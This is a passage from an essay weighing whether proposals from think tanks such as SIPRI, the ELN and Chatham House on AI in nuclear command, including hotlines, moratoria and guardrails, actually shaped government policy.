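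Others had proposed much the same thing in the meantime. Chatham House raised the idea of an "AI hotline" in May. The newsletter aisafetychina describes a Chinese expert who proposed limited talks on incident reporting, crisis communication, early warning and red lines for AI in nuclear command. A Chinese expert writing for a Chinese audience probably had a better chance of reaching Xi's advisers than SIPRI did. The basic idea is also old, and officials who wanted an AI hotline could copy the existing links between Moscow and Washington.

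Proposals made by only one institute would be a better test of influence, because coincidence would be a less likely explanation if governments adopted one. The ELN's candidates include Saltini's moratorium, the exchange of fears that Saltini and Oleg Shakirov recommended, and the framework of 41 guardrails. SIPRI's include rules for encounters between military AI systems, modelled on the code for ships at sea. No nuclear-armed state has announced adopting any of them. Governments did take up human control and a hotline, but nearly everyone in the field was already recommending both.
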